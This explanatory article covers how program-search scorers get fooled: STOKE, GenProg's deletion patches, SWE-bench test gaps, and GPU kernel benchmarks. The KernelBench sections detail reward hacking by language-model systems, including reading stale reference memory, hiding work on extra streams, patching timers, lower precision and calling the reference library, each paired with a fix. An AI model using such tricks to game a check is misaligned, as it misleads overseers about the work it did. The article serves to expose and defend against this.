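The best-known result is for Montgomery multiplication, a step in the arithmetic behind RSA encryption. Starting with 116 lines of unoptimized code from the OpenSSL library, STOKE found an 11-instruction version. It was 16 lines shorter than the code produced by the compiler gcc at its usual high optimization setting (-O3), and ran 1.6 times faster. It was also slightly faster than OpenSSL's own version, which experts had written by hand. The compiler built one large multiplication from four smaller ones, whereas STOKE used a single instruction. According to Schkufza and colleagues, STOKE automatically verified that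 the result was equivalent to the original code.

They also tested 25 small functions from *Hacker's Delight*, a collection of tricks for manipulating bits. One function cycles a variable through three values, using a formula that avoids conditional instructions. STOKE reduced its 41 lines to five by using conditional instructions, which were the better choice on this processor. For the three functions that STOKE could not build from scratch, it matched the compilers by starting from the target. Each phase had 30 minutes on a cluster of 40 dual-core machines, so the method suits short pieces of code that run very often, not whole programs.

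Another example, the published rewrite of SAXPY, is harder to interpret. SAXPY multiplies a list of numbers by a constant *a* and adds a second list, so each result is *ax* + *y*. The rewrite processes four 32-bit numbers at once, which neither compiler did. A reader commenting on *Stochastic program optimization* (2017), a blog summary of a later STOKE paper, noticed that the code multiplies and adds in 16-bit pieces. With *a* = 1, *x* = 65,535 and *y* = 1, the answer should be 65,536, but the printed instructions give 0 because the carry from the lower 16 bits never reaches the upper ones.

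The reader suggested that the program had a bug or had overfitted to small test values. It is unclear whether the search produced these instructions or an error was introduced later. An equivalence check with an accurate model of both instructions would have rejected them. Another commenter questioned the comparison because gcc does not use all the instructions available on a particular processor unless the user enables them.

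### Where the proof stops

Loops were the clearest limit of the original system. STOKE could edit and verify only straight sequences of instructions, so in a loop it worked on the body alone. On a routine that doubles every number in a linked list, it improved the body but could not remove an unnecessary save and reload of a pointer on every pass. The compiler removed both, and its version was faster.

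Later versions can check loops up to a fixed number of passes. The default limit is two, which leaves longer runs unproven. According to the documentation in a copy of *STOKE*, the running time grows exponentially with the limit. For the counting function, whose loop runs once per bit, a limit of 8 roughly covers inputs of up to eight bits, and a limit of 64 covers all inputs. Another method tries to prove loops equivalent without a limit, but the documentation describes the current implementation as not very robust.

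To keep solver time manageable, the original check treated 64-bit multiplication and division as unknown operations, assuming only that the same inputs give the same result. This simplification can't make two different programs look equal, but it can make the check reject a correct rewrite. For example, the solver can't prove from that assumption alone that multiplying by two is the same as shifting every bit one place to the left.

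The solver must also consider every way that two instructions could refer to the same memory location by different addresses. To simplify this, the original STOKE assumed that programs access their temporary storage, the stack, only at fixed distances from a known starting point. According to the later documentation, the checker fully supports memory, even with complicated overlaps, but still covers only some of the processor's instructions.

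A useful rewrite of floating-point code may not be exactly equivalent to the original. Computers round floating-point numbers after each operation, so adding three of them in a different order can change the last digits. A strict check would reject a faster program for a difference that its user doesn't care about. STOKE can instead measure how many representable numbers lie between the original program's result and the rewrite's, and users can trade accuracy for speed. Someone then has to decide how much error is acceptable, and these rewrites can't be verified by proving them exactly equal to the original.

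Finally, the solver's proof relies on a model of the processor. If the model describes an instruction incorrectly, the program can be wrong even though the proof is valid. To reduce this risk, *Stratified synthesis* (2016) derived descriptions of x86-64 instructions automatically, starting with a set whose behaviour was already known. Its descriptions disagreed with existing handwritten ones on 50 instructions, and the handwritten description was wrong in every case. Running the rewrite on a real processor provides some protection because the tests do not depend on the solver's model. The original STOKE ran its tests in an emulator, which could in principle share a mistake with the solver.

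A model can also be accurate but incomplete. Dasgupta, Park and colleagues (2019) wrote a later description of x86-64 that leaves out concurrency, including the rules for when one processor core's changes to memory become visible to another. A proof based on such a model cannot show that reordering two memory writes is safe when another part of the program reads the same memory concurrently.

Language models have since extended superoptimization to longer programs. In *SuperCoder*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) collected 8,072 assembly programs, averaging 130 lines, and trained a model to speed them up, using a reward that combines correctness with speed. Training raised the share of correct outputs from 61.4% to 95.0% and the average speed-up from 1.10 to 1.46 times. Programs this long would be difficult for a solver like STOKE's, especially if they contain loops, so "correct" here most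 likely means that the outputs matched on a set of tests. 5% of the rewritten programs still fail, and a 32-bit shortcut like the one in the counting example could be among those that pass.

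## Automatic bug repair scored by a test suite

STOKE can find the right answer for any input by running the program it started from. A bug-repair tool can't do that, because its starting program is wrong on at least one input and no correct version exists yet. It usually has only a test suite, in which programmers have recorded what the program should do in some cases. The tool scores its rewrites on those tests and stops when a rewrite passes all of them. Researchers call such a rewrite a plausible patch. It may be correct, or it may fail on inputs that the tests don't cover.

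GenProg, which first appeared in 2009, showed that this approach could produce patches for real C programs. Its wrong patches are unusually well documented because its developers published their patches and test scripts, so other researchers could check them.

### How GenProg edits and scores a program

GenProg needs the program's source code and two kinds of test. A bug test is one that the original program fails because of the bug. A regression test is one that it passes and should go on passing. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, in *GenProg* (2012), define the score of a candidate *P* as a weighted sum:

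score(*P*) = *W*₁ × (regression tests that *P* passes) + *W*₂ × (bug tests that *P* passes)

A higher score is better, and a candidate that doesn't compile scores zero. In the GenProg experiments, each program had one bug test, worth 10 points, and typically two to six regression tests, worth 1 point each. The bug test was worth more to emphasize repairing the fault. *Astor* (2018), a repair framework that includes a Java version of GenProg, counts failing tests instead, so a lower score is better and zero means that every test passes.

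GenProg edits whole statements. With equal probability, it deletes a statement, inserts a copy of another statement after it, or swaps the two. It never writes a new statement. Le Goues and colleagues assumed that a programmer who forgot a check in one place had probably written it correctly somewhere else, so the search only needs to copy it.

To decide where to edit, GenProg records which statements each test executes. A statement that only the bug test executes gets a weight of 1. If a regression test also executes it, its weight is 0.01 in the first attempt and zero in the second, which runs only if the first fails. GenProg never edits statements that the bug test doesn't reach, though it can copy them. Each attempt ran for at most ten generations with a population of 40.

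When a candidate passes every test, GenProg trims it, because the random edits usually include many that do nothing useful. It removes changes until removing any more would make a test fail.

Across 16 programs, 77% of GenProg's trials produced a patch, in about six minutes on average. One program was nullhttpd, a small web server. Browsers use POST requests to send data to a server, such as a filled-in form. Nullhttpd did not check the length that a POST request declared for its data, so an attacker could declare a negative length, overflow a block of memory and take control of the machine. GenProg's five-line patch sent POST data through an existing function that checked the length. The developers had fixed the bug differently, but GenProg's patch also removed the vulnerability and kept POST requests working.

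### Three patches that passed their tests

That result depended on one regression test. Weimer (2013), one of GenProg's developers, recalled in the talk *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* an early run on the same server with five regression tests, including one that fetched the index page. GenProg's patch removed the handling of POST requests altogether. With a sixth test added, GenProg produced the good repair.

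With the weights from the 2012 experiments, and assuming that the sixth test sends an ordinary POST request, the scores come out like this:

| Version of the server | Score with five regression tests | Score with a sixth, for POST |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with the bug | 5 | 6 |
| POST removed | 15 | 15 |
| POST repaired | 15 | 16 |

With five tests, the broken server and the repaired one both get the highest possible score, and the search stops at whichever it finds first. The sixth test puts the correct version ahead by a point and keeps the search from stopping at the broken one. But the server without POST still ranks far above the original. The bug test is worth ten points, so a candidate that passes it can break nine regression tests and still outscore the program it came from. The search may therefore spend much of its time building on broken versions, although it can't return them,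 because only a candidate that passes every test counts as a repair.

In another case, MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a sorting program. According to Weimer, the tests checked that the output was in sorted order, and GenProg's fix was to always output the empty set. An empty list has no items out of order, so it passes, as would any fixed sorted list such as 1, 2, 3. Adding more tests of the same kind with different input lists would not catch the error. The tests also needed to check that the output contained exactly the items in the input.

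Weimer's third example comes from repairs to compiled programs. The test compared the program's output file with a file of trusted output, and GenProg's fix deleted the trusted file and output nothing. Lehman and colleagues describe what appears to be the same case and add that once one candidate had deleted the files, the other candidates also got perfect scores, so a candidate's score depended on what an earlier one had done to the disk. A better comparison would not have been enough, because the expected output also had to be stored where the candidates couldn't write.

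Weimer gave each of these accounts a few lines on a slide, without code or counts. He also co-authored the Lehman collection, so the two sources aren't independent. The server case has the best support because the 2012 paper describes the program, the bug and a test suite that included POST.

Weimer drew a rule from such cases, which is to check before running a search whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes would pass the tests. An empty program would pass any test that only checks that some bad text is absent from the output, because it prints nothing.

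### What happened when outsiders checked the patches

*A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, 2012) reported that GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large open-source programs, at about $8 each. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) reexamined those patches and the published patches of two related tools, AE and RSRepair, which searches at random.

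They applied each patch, recompiled the program, ran it on the inputs in the original test suite and compared the outputs with the correct ones. They then analysed the patches that passed by hand. For each patch they judged wrong, they wrote a test that exposed the error and checked that the developers' version passed it.

| Tool | Patches checked | Plausible | Correct | Plausible patches equivalent to one deletion |
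|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

(The last column includes patches that amount to inserting one `return` or `exit`, which cuts off the code after it.)

Nearly three quarters of GenProg's patches did not produce the right outputs for the tests they had passed. Of the 55 bugs reported as fixed, 18 had at least one plausible patch, meaning one that produced the right outputs for all the tests, and two had a correct patch.

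The test scripts caused the first drop, from 55 to 18. For libtiff, a library for reading and writing images, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, the conventional signal for success, without checking the image. GenProg produced 155 patches for libtiff, and 137 of them passed despite wrong outputs. Qi and colleagues call such a check a weak proxy, meaning that it tests for something easier to achieve than the correct result.

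GenProg's test harness for PHP, a programming language, had two faults. It ran PHP's own test script, which is written in PHP, with the patched version of the interpreter, so a broken patch could affect the script that was testing it. The harness also misread the result. On Unix, the status number it received holds the exit code in its upper eight bits, while the lower bits record whether a crash ended the program. The harness shifted the number eight places to the right, which discarded the lower bits, and accepted the patch if the result was zero. An ordinary failure with exit code 1 has the status 256, which becomes 1, so the harness rejected the patch. A segmentation fault, a crash caused by an illegal memory access, typically has the status 11, which becomes 0, so the harness accepted the patch.

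Weimer had described this fault two years earlier, summing up the resulting patch as "always segfault". As with the trusted-output file, the tests themselves may have been good, but there was an error in the code that ran them and reported their results.

Fixing the scripts would not have prevented the second drop, from 18 bugs to two, because the remaining patches did pass the tests and most were still wrong.

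Hand labels call for some caution. *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2018) notes that researchers in this field often judge the patches of their own tools and of competing ones, and some of the researchers behind the 2015 study were building competitors to GenProg. But they published a failing test for every patch they called incorrect, so readers can check those labels themselves. GenProg's developers had selected the benchmark, so the choice of bugs doesn't explain the result either. However, Qi and colleagues counted 36 of the benchmark's 105 entries as deliberate changes to what the program did rather than bugs.

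Patches for Java programs did somewhat better. Qi and colleagues cite an early report on Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, in which 8 of 42 plausible patches were undoubtedly correct. A fuller analysis of that experiment covered 84 patches. It classed 11 as correct and 61, nearly three quarters, as incorrect, leaving 12 undecided.

### A tool that can only delete

Since most plausible patches turned out to be deletions, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that only makes deletions. It forces an `if` condition to be always true or always false, inserts a `return` so that the rest of a function never runs, or removes a statement. It uses no population, recombination or random choice. It works through a ranked list of up to 500 suspicious statements and tries these edits in a fixed order, generating fewer than 1,700 candidates per bug.

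Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct patches for three, the same totals as AE. GenProg had found plausible patches for 18 and correct patches for two. On this benchmark, GenProg's genetic search did no better than Kali's method of systematically switching off pieces of the program.

Deleting code is sometimes the correct fix. For two of Kali's three correct patches, the developers had also deleted an `if` statement. Even the wrong patches often pointed to the line or function that the developers later changed, so Qi and colleagues suggest using Kali as a debugging aid, not to produce fixes.

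### Why deletion wins

A bug test checks that a particular failure no longer occurs, but it usually checks much less of the feature in which the failure occurs. Qi and colleagues repeatedly found that only one test exercised the faulty feature, so removing the feature stopped the failure without changing the result of any other test. Such a suite can serve human programmers well enough, because they know what the feature is for and wouldn't think of removing it to fix a bug.

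GenProg's way of choosing where to edit makes the problem worse. It concentrates on statements that the bug test executes and the regression tests do not, because the fault is likely to be there and edits are unlikely to disturb anything else. But GenProg can also delete these statements without failing a regression test, since no regression test runs them. A particular deletion is also easier to find than a particular insertion, which requires picking the right statement to copy from anywhere in the program.

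The trimming step could also turn a good repair into a bad one after the search has found it. Suppose a candidate deletes the faulty POST code and inserts a working replacement. If no test sends an ordinary POST request, the deletion alone passes every test, so GenProg can trim the replacement as unnecessary.

The damage depends on what the deleted code did. In one libtiff bug, a check against integer overflow (a number growing too large for its storage) fired when it shouldn't have. The suite tested for that mistake but had no test in which the check needed to fire. The patches removed the check, which brought back a known security hole that let a remote attacker run code of their choice. Other patches left programs unable to do ordinary work like decompressing files. Some removed the code that sets up a variable, so whether the patched program passed depended on what happened to be in memory.

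GenProg's developers view some deletions more favourably. OpenLDAP, a directory server, could crash while processing long request tags, and GenProg's patch deleted the whole loop that read them. That limits the server to 127 tags, but the protocol defines only about 30, so the patch doesn't affect any legitimate request. There is a good case that the patched server does what its designer intends on every relevant input, which would make the patch correct.

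Their patch for a PHP security bug is harder to defend as a correct repair, because it disables the normal PHP feature of replacing single characters in a string. When they replayed 12,000 historical PHP requests to a web server with the patch in place, the share of responses that differed by even one byte was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) revisit this case in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* and argue that losing a rarely used feature can be acceptable when a vulnerability is severe and no person is available to fix it. They also consider it too strict to require that a patch match the developers' fix.

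That argument works for an emergency measure on one server, where someone can look at the traffic and decide. It doesn't justify relying on the score, which was the same whether the deleted code handled nonexistent tags or guarded against an attack. Past traffic can also be a poor guide to whether a security check is needed, since it may not include any attacks.

### Would more tests have helped?

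The sixth test solved the problem for the web server, but more tests did not lead GenProg to correct patches when Qi and colleagues added them. They repaired the faulty scripts, added the tests that exposed each wrong patch, and reran GenProg with the same random seeds. It produced 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all plausible but wrong. After they added two more tests that ruled those out, GenProg produced no patches.

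The better tests were useful for rejecting bad patches, since returning no patch is better than returning one that introduces a security hole. But they could not supply the correct patch. One likely reason is that GenProg could not build it from whole statements copied from the same program. SPR, a later tool with a richer set of edits, could in principle produce correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg could produce only three of those patches.

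The score also gave the search little guidance. Most of the bugs had only one bug test, so there was no intermediate score between the broken program and a plausible patch. A genetic search can then become little better than a random one. RSRepair, which doesn't use the score to guide its search, reportedly found its patches faster than GenProg.

A richer set of edits brings in more wrong patches along with the correct ones. Of the 20 bugs for which SPR could produce a correct patch, that patch was the first to pass the tests in only 12. Its successor, Prophet, raised the number to 14 by learning from past human fixes what a good patch tends to look like and trying the most promising candidates first. Both tools used the tests to accept or reject patches, but Prophet added information from outside the test suite. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces* (Long and Rinard, 2016) examined both tools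 and found that wrong patches that passed every test far outnumbered correct ones.

Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) objected that earlier evaluations had used the same tests to produce a patch and to judge it correct. Those tests can't distinguish a real repair from a patch that breaks desired but untested behaviour. They therefore evaluated GenProg and a second tool on 998 bugs using tests held out from the search. Held-out tests show how bad the problem is, but they don't help the search find a better patch, because the search never sees them.

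Writing tests by hand is slow, so researchers tried to generate them. A computer can easily produce thousands of inputs, for example by fuzzing (feeding a program random or slightly damaged data), but generating the correct output for each input is much harder. Crashes are the main errors that can be detected without knowing the correct output, because a crash is almost always wrong whatever the input. *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020) lists several tools that generate extra inputs to strengthen the test suite, including Opad, which uses fuzzing. In its published evaluation, Opad filtered out 321 of 427 (about 75%) overfitted patches, meaning patches that pass the given tests but are otherwise wrong.

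A filter like this works well against a patch that removes a safety check, since the right input then makes the program crash. It does little to catch a patch that removes a feature without causing crashes, such as one that makes a server refuse every POST request or a sorting program print nothing.

To catch those, the generated tests need expected outputs. One source is the original program, which handles most inputs correctly. *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019) summarizes a study that distinguished patches that break something that used to work from patches that fix the bug only in part. Generated tests were effective against the first kind, which makes sense because the original program's output shows what used to work. The original program can't provide the expected outputs needed to catch the second kind, because it is wrong on the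 inputs that trigger the bug. A test generated from it may even record the bug as the expected behaviour.

In a separate experiment on Java bugs, adding generated tests often changed which patch the tool returned but did not lead it to replace incorrect patches with correct ones. This agrees with the GenProg reruns. When a test rules out one wrong patch, the search continues to the next candidate that passes, which is often wrong too.

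Qi and colleagues point out that asking for more than this is circular. Often the easiest way to learn the correct output for an input that triggers a bug is to fix the bug by hand and run the fixed program. Someone with a new bug has no fixed version to run, but researchers who evaluate a tool on old bugs can use the developers' fix. *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* describes evaluations that did this, generating tests from the correct version of a program.

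All of these figures are for tools from the 2010s, which mostly rearranged existing code or made small changes using fixed patterns, so they are poor evidence for how often a current language model writes a wrong patch. But the weakness in the tests doesn't depend on who or what writes the patch.

### Language-model patches and the tests of SWE-bench

A language model can write new code, so it isn't limited to statements already in the program. It can also read a description of the bug to learn what the feature is for. SWE-bench tests language models on real issues from open-source Python projects. A system receives the issue text and the project's code, writes a patch, and gets credit if the patch passes a selection of the project's tests.

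*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined patches that the benchmark had counted as successes. One flaw was that the benchmark's validation skipped test files the developers had not modified in their own fix. A patch could therefore break older behaviour that an existing test covered and still count as a success. The study concludes that this significantly overestimated the systems' performance.

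Running the whole suite would correct that error but would still miss whatever the suite doesn't cover. The study therefore introduced PatchDiff, which generates tests on which two patches for the same issue behave differently. The researchers used it to compare plausible patches with the developers' fix, found some that behaved differently, and then examined whether those patches were correct.

They needed this second step because a difference isn't always an error. Suppose an issue describes a function that crashes on an empty list. The developers make it return zero, while the model makes it raise a clear error message. The issue didn't specify either behavior, and some users might prefer the model's. Other differences are clearly errors, such as when a patch handles the example in the issue but not a closely related input. The study also highlights patches that fix the reported problem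 but change other behavior, which a test written for the issue would not normally check.

Unlike GenProg, a system evaluated on SWE-bench doesn't normally have access to the tests that decide its result, so its patches haven't been selected for passing them. Some wrong patches still pass because the tests are incomplete. If someone generates many patches for a bug and keeps one that passes the available tests, that reintroduces selection, which favors wrong patches that pass and are easier to produce than the right one.

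How much a wrong patch matters depends on whether it goes to a developer or is deployed automatically, with nobody to correct it. In their 2025 retrospective, Le Goues and colleagues report that industrial developers they talked to now seem more willing to take a slightly wrong suggestion and fix it. They cite a 2024 study in which correct suggestions greatly improved people's chances of fixing a bug, compared with having only the tests. Overfitted suggestions reduced those chances, but by a smaller amount.

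PatchDiff can't check whether a patch for a new bug is correct, because it needs a trusted fix to compare against. It could still compare two candidate patches. If both pass every test but behave differently on some generated input, a programmer can decide which behaviour is right for that input, which is much less work than writing a complete test suite.

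## GPU kernel search scored by measured speed

A search for faster code starts from a program that already works, so the scorer can run that program to get the right answers, as STOKE did. During its search, STOKE estimated running time without measuring it. Most searches on a graphics processor (GPU) run and time each candidate, because running time there depends heavily on memory traffic and on how many calculations overlap. The score can then be wrong because of a timing error as well as an error in checking the output.

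A GPU kernel is a small program that thousands of threads run at once on different pieces of data. When a kernel adds two lists of a million numbers, for instance, each thread might add one pair. Most of a neural network's running time goes to kernels that work on large arrays of numbers called tensors. Most people who build networks never write a kernel, because they use PyTorch, a machine-learning library that calls kernels written by experts. A custom kernel, often written in NVIDIA's CUDA, can still be faster, for example by combining several operations so that the GPU doesn't have to store and reload the intermediate results.

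### How KernelBench scores a kernel

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains 250 tasks for language models. Each task is a short PyTorch program, called the reference, and the model has to write a faster replacement. A hundred tasks contain a single operation, a hundred a short sequence of operations, and fifty a whole network. The scorer runs the reference and the replacement on five random inputs and compares their outputs. It also times both programs over repeated runs and calculates the speed-up, which is the reference's time divided by the replacement's.

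The comparison allows for rounding by accepting outputs that differ by a small amount, called the tolerance. *The FM Agent* (2025), which describes a later search system, gives KernelBench's tolerance as 10⁻², so a value can be off by about 0.01 and still pass.

To compare models over *N* tasks, Ouyang and colleagues count the share of tasks with a candidate that is both correct and more than *p* times as fast as the reference:

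fast*ₚ* = (1/*N*) × (number of tasks with a correct candidate and a speed-up above *p*)

A candidate must pass the correctness comparison before its speed counts, so it can't make up for a failed comparison by being fast, as the "divisible by 4" rule could. With *p* = 1, an exploit that passes with a false speed-up of 100x counts no more than a kernel with a real speed-up of 1.1x. A search that ranks candidates by speed-up would rank the exploit higher.

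### Sakana AI's claims and its correction

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that uses language models to search for fast kernels (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025, *The AI CUDA Engineer*). A model first translates the PyTorch reference into CUDA, using error messages to correct its attempts until the output matches. An evolutionary search then tries to make the kernel faster. Each prompt shows up to five earlier kernels that passed the check, sorted from slowest to fastest, and a group of models generates four new candidates. A fake kernel that passes the check with a very high score therefore appears in later prompts as the best example.

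The company reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's for 186 of the 250 KernelBench tasks. The median speed-up was 1.52x on those tasks and 1.34x across all 250. The largest speed-ups attracted more attention. On their project page, Lange and colleagues claimed speed-ups of 381x for instance normalization, which rescales each channel of an image, and 147x for multiplying lower triangular matrices, which contain only zeros above the diagonal.

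The arithmetic alone makes the 147x figure suspicious. Multiplying two full *n* × *n* matrices takes *n*³ multiplications. If both are lower triangular, skipping the known zeros reduces this to about *n*³/6. Better use of the hardware could add to that sixfold saving, but reaching 147x would take another factor of nearly 25. In the paper's side experiments on this task, the optimized kernels ran at about 0.4 to 4.5 times PyTorch's speed.

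Sakana had also released about 30,600 of its kernels, so outsiders could run them. Import AI (2025) reported that a Twitter user examined some and found that the system was exploiting how the evaluation code used memory. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training* reported that another check found a slowdown where the company had claimed a speed-up, and that Lucas Beyer of OpenAI blamed a subtle mistake in the code.

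The company accepted the criticism within days. The corrected paper credits the user, main_horse, and says the exploit let the system avoid the correctness check "in a small percentage of cases". Halfacree, in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), quotes a company statement that instead says "in a number of cases", and neither version gives a count. In the statement, the company also said the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks and apologized to readers.

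The corrected paper still reports 186 successful tasks and a median speed-up of 1.52x. If the exploit affected only a few kernels, those figures may be close to correct, since a few false results barely change a median. False results are much more likely to affect the list of largest speed-ups, because a kernel that skips its work usually runs faster than one that does it.

### How a kernel that does nothing can pass

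Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the group behind the benchmark, describes the memory exploit without naming Sakana. The candidate does no work, but the scorer reads its output from the same region of memory that the reference used. Given how PyTorch manages memory, the likely sequence goes like this:

1. The scorer runs the reference. PyTorch reserves a block of GPU memory, and the reference writes the right answer there.
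2. The scorer keeps a copy of the answer and releases the block. PyTorch marks the block as free but doesn't erase it, because erasing takes time.
3. The candidate asks for an output tensor of the same size. It uses `torch::empty`, which reserves memory without clearing it, and PyTorch hands over the block it has just freed.
4. The candidate's kernel writes nothing, and the candidate returns the tensor.
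5. The scorer compares the tensor with its copy. Every number matches, because the reference wrote them all.

The kernel finishes almost at once, so its measured speed-up is enormous. `torch::empty` is the normal choice for a kernel that is about to fill the whole tensor, so its use isn't suspicious in itself. A kernel that fills only part of the tensor can pass in the same way if the rest still holds the reference's answer.

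Testing on more inputs doesn't help, because the reference leaves a new correct answer in memory for each one. Running the candidate before the reference would stop this version of the exploit, and so would filling free memory with meaningless values before the candidate runs.

An ordinary bug can produce such a kernel, even if the model has learned nothing about PyTorch's memory. Each thread normally checks whether its position lies inside the tensor and stops if it doesn't. If the model reverses this check, every thread that should do work stops immediately. A sound scorer would reject the kernel the first time it compared outputs, but this scorer can give it the best score of the search. Halfacree's original article had already mentioned that Sakana discarded some early results because they reused output from an earlier PyTorch run, so the company had caught some cases of this kind and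 missed others.

### Work that finishes after the clock stops

A kernel can also compute the right answer and get a false time. A GPU takes its work from queues called streams. It finishes the jobs in one stream in order, but different streams can run at the same time. Slightly simplified, KernelBench's timer does this:

```
start.record(main_stream)
candidate(inputs)
end.record(main_stream)
synchronize()
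```

Each `record` puts a marker in the main stream, and the GPU notes the time when it reaches that marker. If the candidate creates a second stream and runs a 10-millisecond calculation there, the main stream has nothing to do between the two markers, so the GPU reaches the second one almost immediately. The last line then waits for all the streams to finish, so the output is complete and correct when the scorer reads it.

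Li, Wang and colleagues (*CUDA-L1*, 2025) found this exploit while training a model by reinforcement learning with measured speed-up as the reward. In their first version, 82 of the 250 generated kernels (32.8%) used extra streams to appear faster than they were, and the overall measured speed-up was 18x. They changed the timer so that the main stream waits for all the others before the second time stamp. A kernel that uses several streams to overlap independent calculations still gets credit for the time it saves. They also found that telling the model in the prompt not to cheat was not enough.

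Another exploit delays the calculation without using a second stream. Instead of multiplying two matrices, the candidate returns an object that looks like a tensor but only stores the two inputs. The multiplication happens after timing has ended, when the correctness check reads the values. Li and colleagues, who credit GitHub users with detecting this, now require an ordinary PyTorch tensor backed by real memory before timing ends.

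A candidate can also tamper with the timer. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a later benchmark, found that 134 submissions (3.3%) replaced functions such as `elapsed_time` so that they reported a shorter time. Another 100 (2.5%) hid work on extra streams, much less than the 32.8% in CUDA-L1. These two rates aren't comparable, because the CUDA-L1 rate comes from a model training against a faulty timer, while the SOL-ExecBench rate covers every submission to a benchmark that already checked for the exploit.

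Repeating a measurement doesn't expose this kind of false time. For any speed-up above 3x, Li and colleagues ran the kernel again on a second GPU and accepted the result if the two measurements differed by less than 10%. This protects against measurement noise, but a kernel that hides its work on another stream will look equally fast on both GPUs.

A calculation from the hardware's specifications can catch the most extreme cases. Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on NVIDIA's H100. This takes about 137 billion operations, and the chip can do at most about 990 trillion a second. The arithmetic therefore takes at least 0.138 milliseconds, longer than the 0.029-millisecond minimum for moving the data to and from memory. A kernel timed at less than 0.138 milliseconds can't be doing all the work. The check misses smaller false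 speed-ups. If the reference takes ten times the minimum, a kernel with a false speed-up of 5x appears to take twice the minimum, which is physically possible.

### Tasks with almost the same answer every time

Some of KernelBench's original tasks have outputs that hardly depend on the input. One task applies a convolution (a computationally heavy operation common in image processing), averages the result over all channels, adds a constant, and applies softmax across the channels. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The averaging leaves only one channel, so its share is always 1. The task then applies the hyperbolic tangent and multiplies by a fixed factor, so the output is always about 0.76 times that factor.

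*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) includes a kernel for this task with a speed-up of 123.6x. The code still contains the convolution loops but writes the constant instead of their result. The compiler can then delete the loops because their result is never used.

The kernel gives the right answer on every valid input for this task, so it is a correct rewrite. But it is not evidence that the system can speed up a convolution, which is the part of the task that takes the most computation and presumably the reason for including it. The February paper had listed the task among its highlights, with a speed-up of 84x. Sakana had checked its top kernels on a range of inputs, but a kernel that returns a constant passes that check if the constant is always right.

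A second highlighted task, with a speedup of almost 85x, ends by normalizing a set of values and averaging them. Normalizing shifts the values so that their average is zero, and the layer then multiplies each channel by a scale factor and adds an offset. If all the scale factors are equal, as they usually are before training, the final average is a constant that depends only on the offsets and not on the input. After training, the scale factors normally differ, so a kernel that still returned that constant would be wrong. To expose this shortcut, tests would have to use several sets of weights, not just more inputs.

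### What the tolerance lets through

A loose tolerance lets a wrong answer pass when the correct values are small. Suppose a kernel applies softmax to 10,000 random numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. The outputs add up to 1, so they average 0.0001, and the largest is typically around 0.003. A kernel that writes only zeros therefore passes a check with a tolerance of 0.01. Lange and colleagues flag KernelBench's plain softmax task partly because all its outputs lie between −0.01 and 0.01.

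The tolerance can also hide stale results. In CUDA-L1, some kernels stored each output under the memory address of its input and returned the stored output whenever that address came up again. If a new input occupies an old address, the kernel returns the output for the earlier input. That should fail the comparison, but Li and colleagues found a few cases in which the two outputs were close enough to pass. *SOL-ExecBench* found that 67 submissions (1.6%) used a related exploit, saving correct results during the correctness check and replaying them during timing.

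The most common exploit in *SOL-ExecBench* was lower precision, found in 259 submissions (6.4%). The task asks for 32-bit numbers, but the candidate calculates with 16-bit ones, which modern GPUs handle much faster, then converts the result back. A 16-bit floating-point number has about three significant digits, so a single rounding near 1 causes an error of at most about 0.0005, well within a tolerance of 0.01. Many neural networks work well at this precision, but if the reference has to use 32-bit arithmetic, much of the measured speed-up comes from doing an easier calculation.

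*The FM Agent* tightened the tolerance from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴, so a kernel that writes only zeros would fail in the softmax example. The tighter limit also makes the scorer more likely to reject a good kernel for rounding differently, a problem STOKE's users faced with floating-point code. A relative tolerance works better for small outputs. If the error can be at most 1% of the correct value, a kernel that returns 0 instead of 0.003 fails.

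### Calling the reference library

Some candidate programs call PyTorch's kernels instead of implementing their own. *Kevin* (2025), a paper on training models to write CUDA, describes three ways a small model did this: it copied the reference, inherited its method, or called it inside a `try`/`except` statement. With `try`/`except`, a program can try a custom kernel and fall back on PyTorch if the kernel crashes, so a broken kernel goes unnoticed.

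These copies give the right output with a speed-up of only about 1x, but they still rank first if every genuine attempt fails or runs more slowly. In tests by Ouyang and colleagues, language models beat PyTorch on fewer than 20% of tasks. *Kevin* offers the same explanation for what happened in training. When a model couldn't write a correct kernel, the copies were probably the only outputs with a positive reward, so training reinforced them.

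A stronger model reduced the problem but didn't end it. On tasks with several operations, it wrote custom code for the simple ones and left the convolutions, the part worth optimizing, to PyTorch. The training now gives zero reward to any response containing PyTorch's functional operators. This rule is easy to enforce, but it also rejects sensible programs that speed up one step and leave the rest to a library that already does it well.

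Banning library calls doesn't guarantee that the custom kernel does anything useful. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists kernels that only copy a finished result, kernels whose output the program ignores, and kernels the program defines but never calls. To find them, the paper uses reachability analysis, which traces which parts of a program can run, and a language model that judges the code.

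### What the repairs cost in reported speed-up

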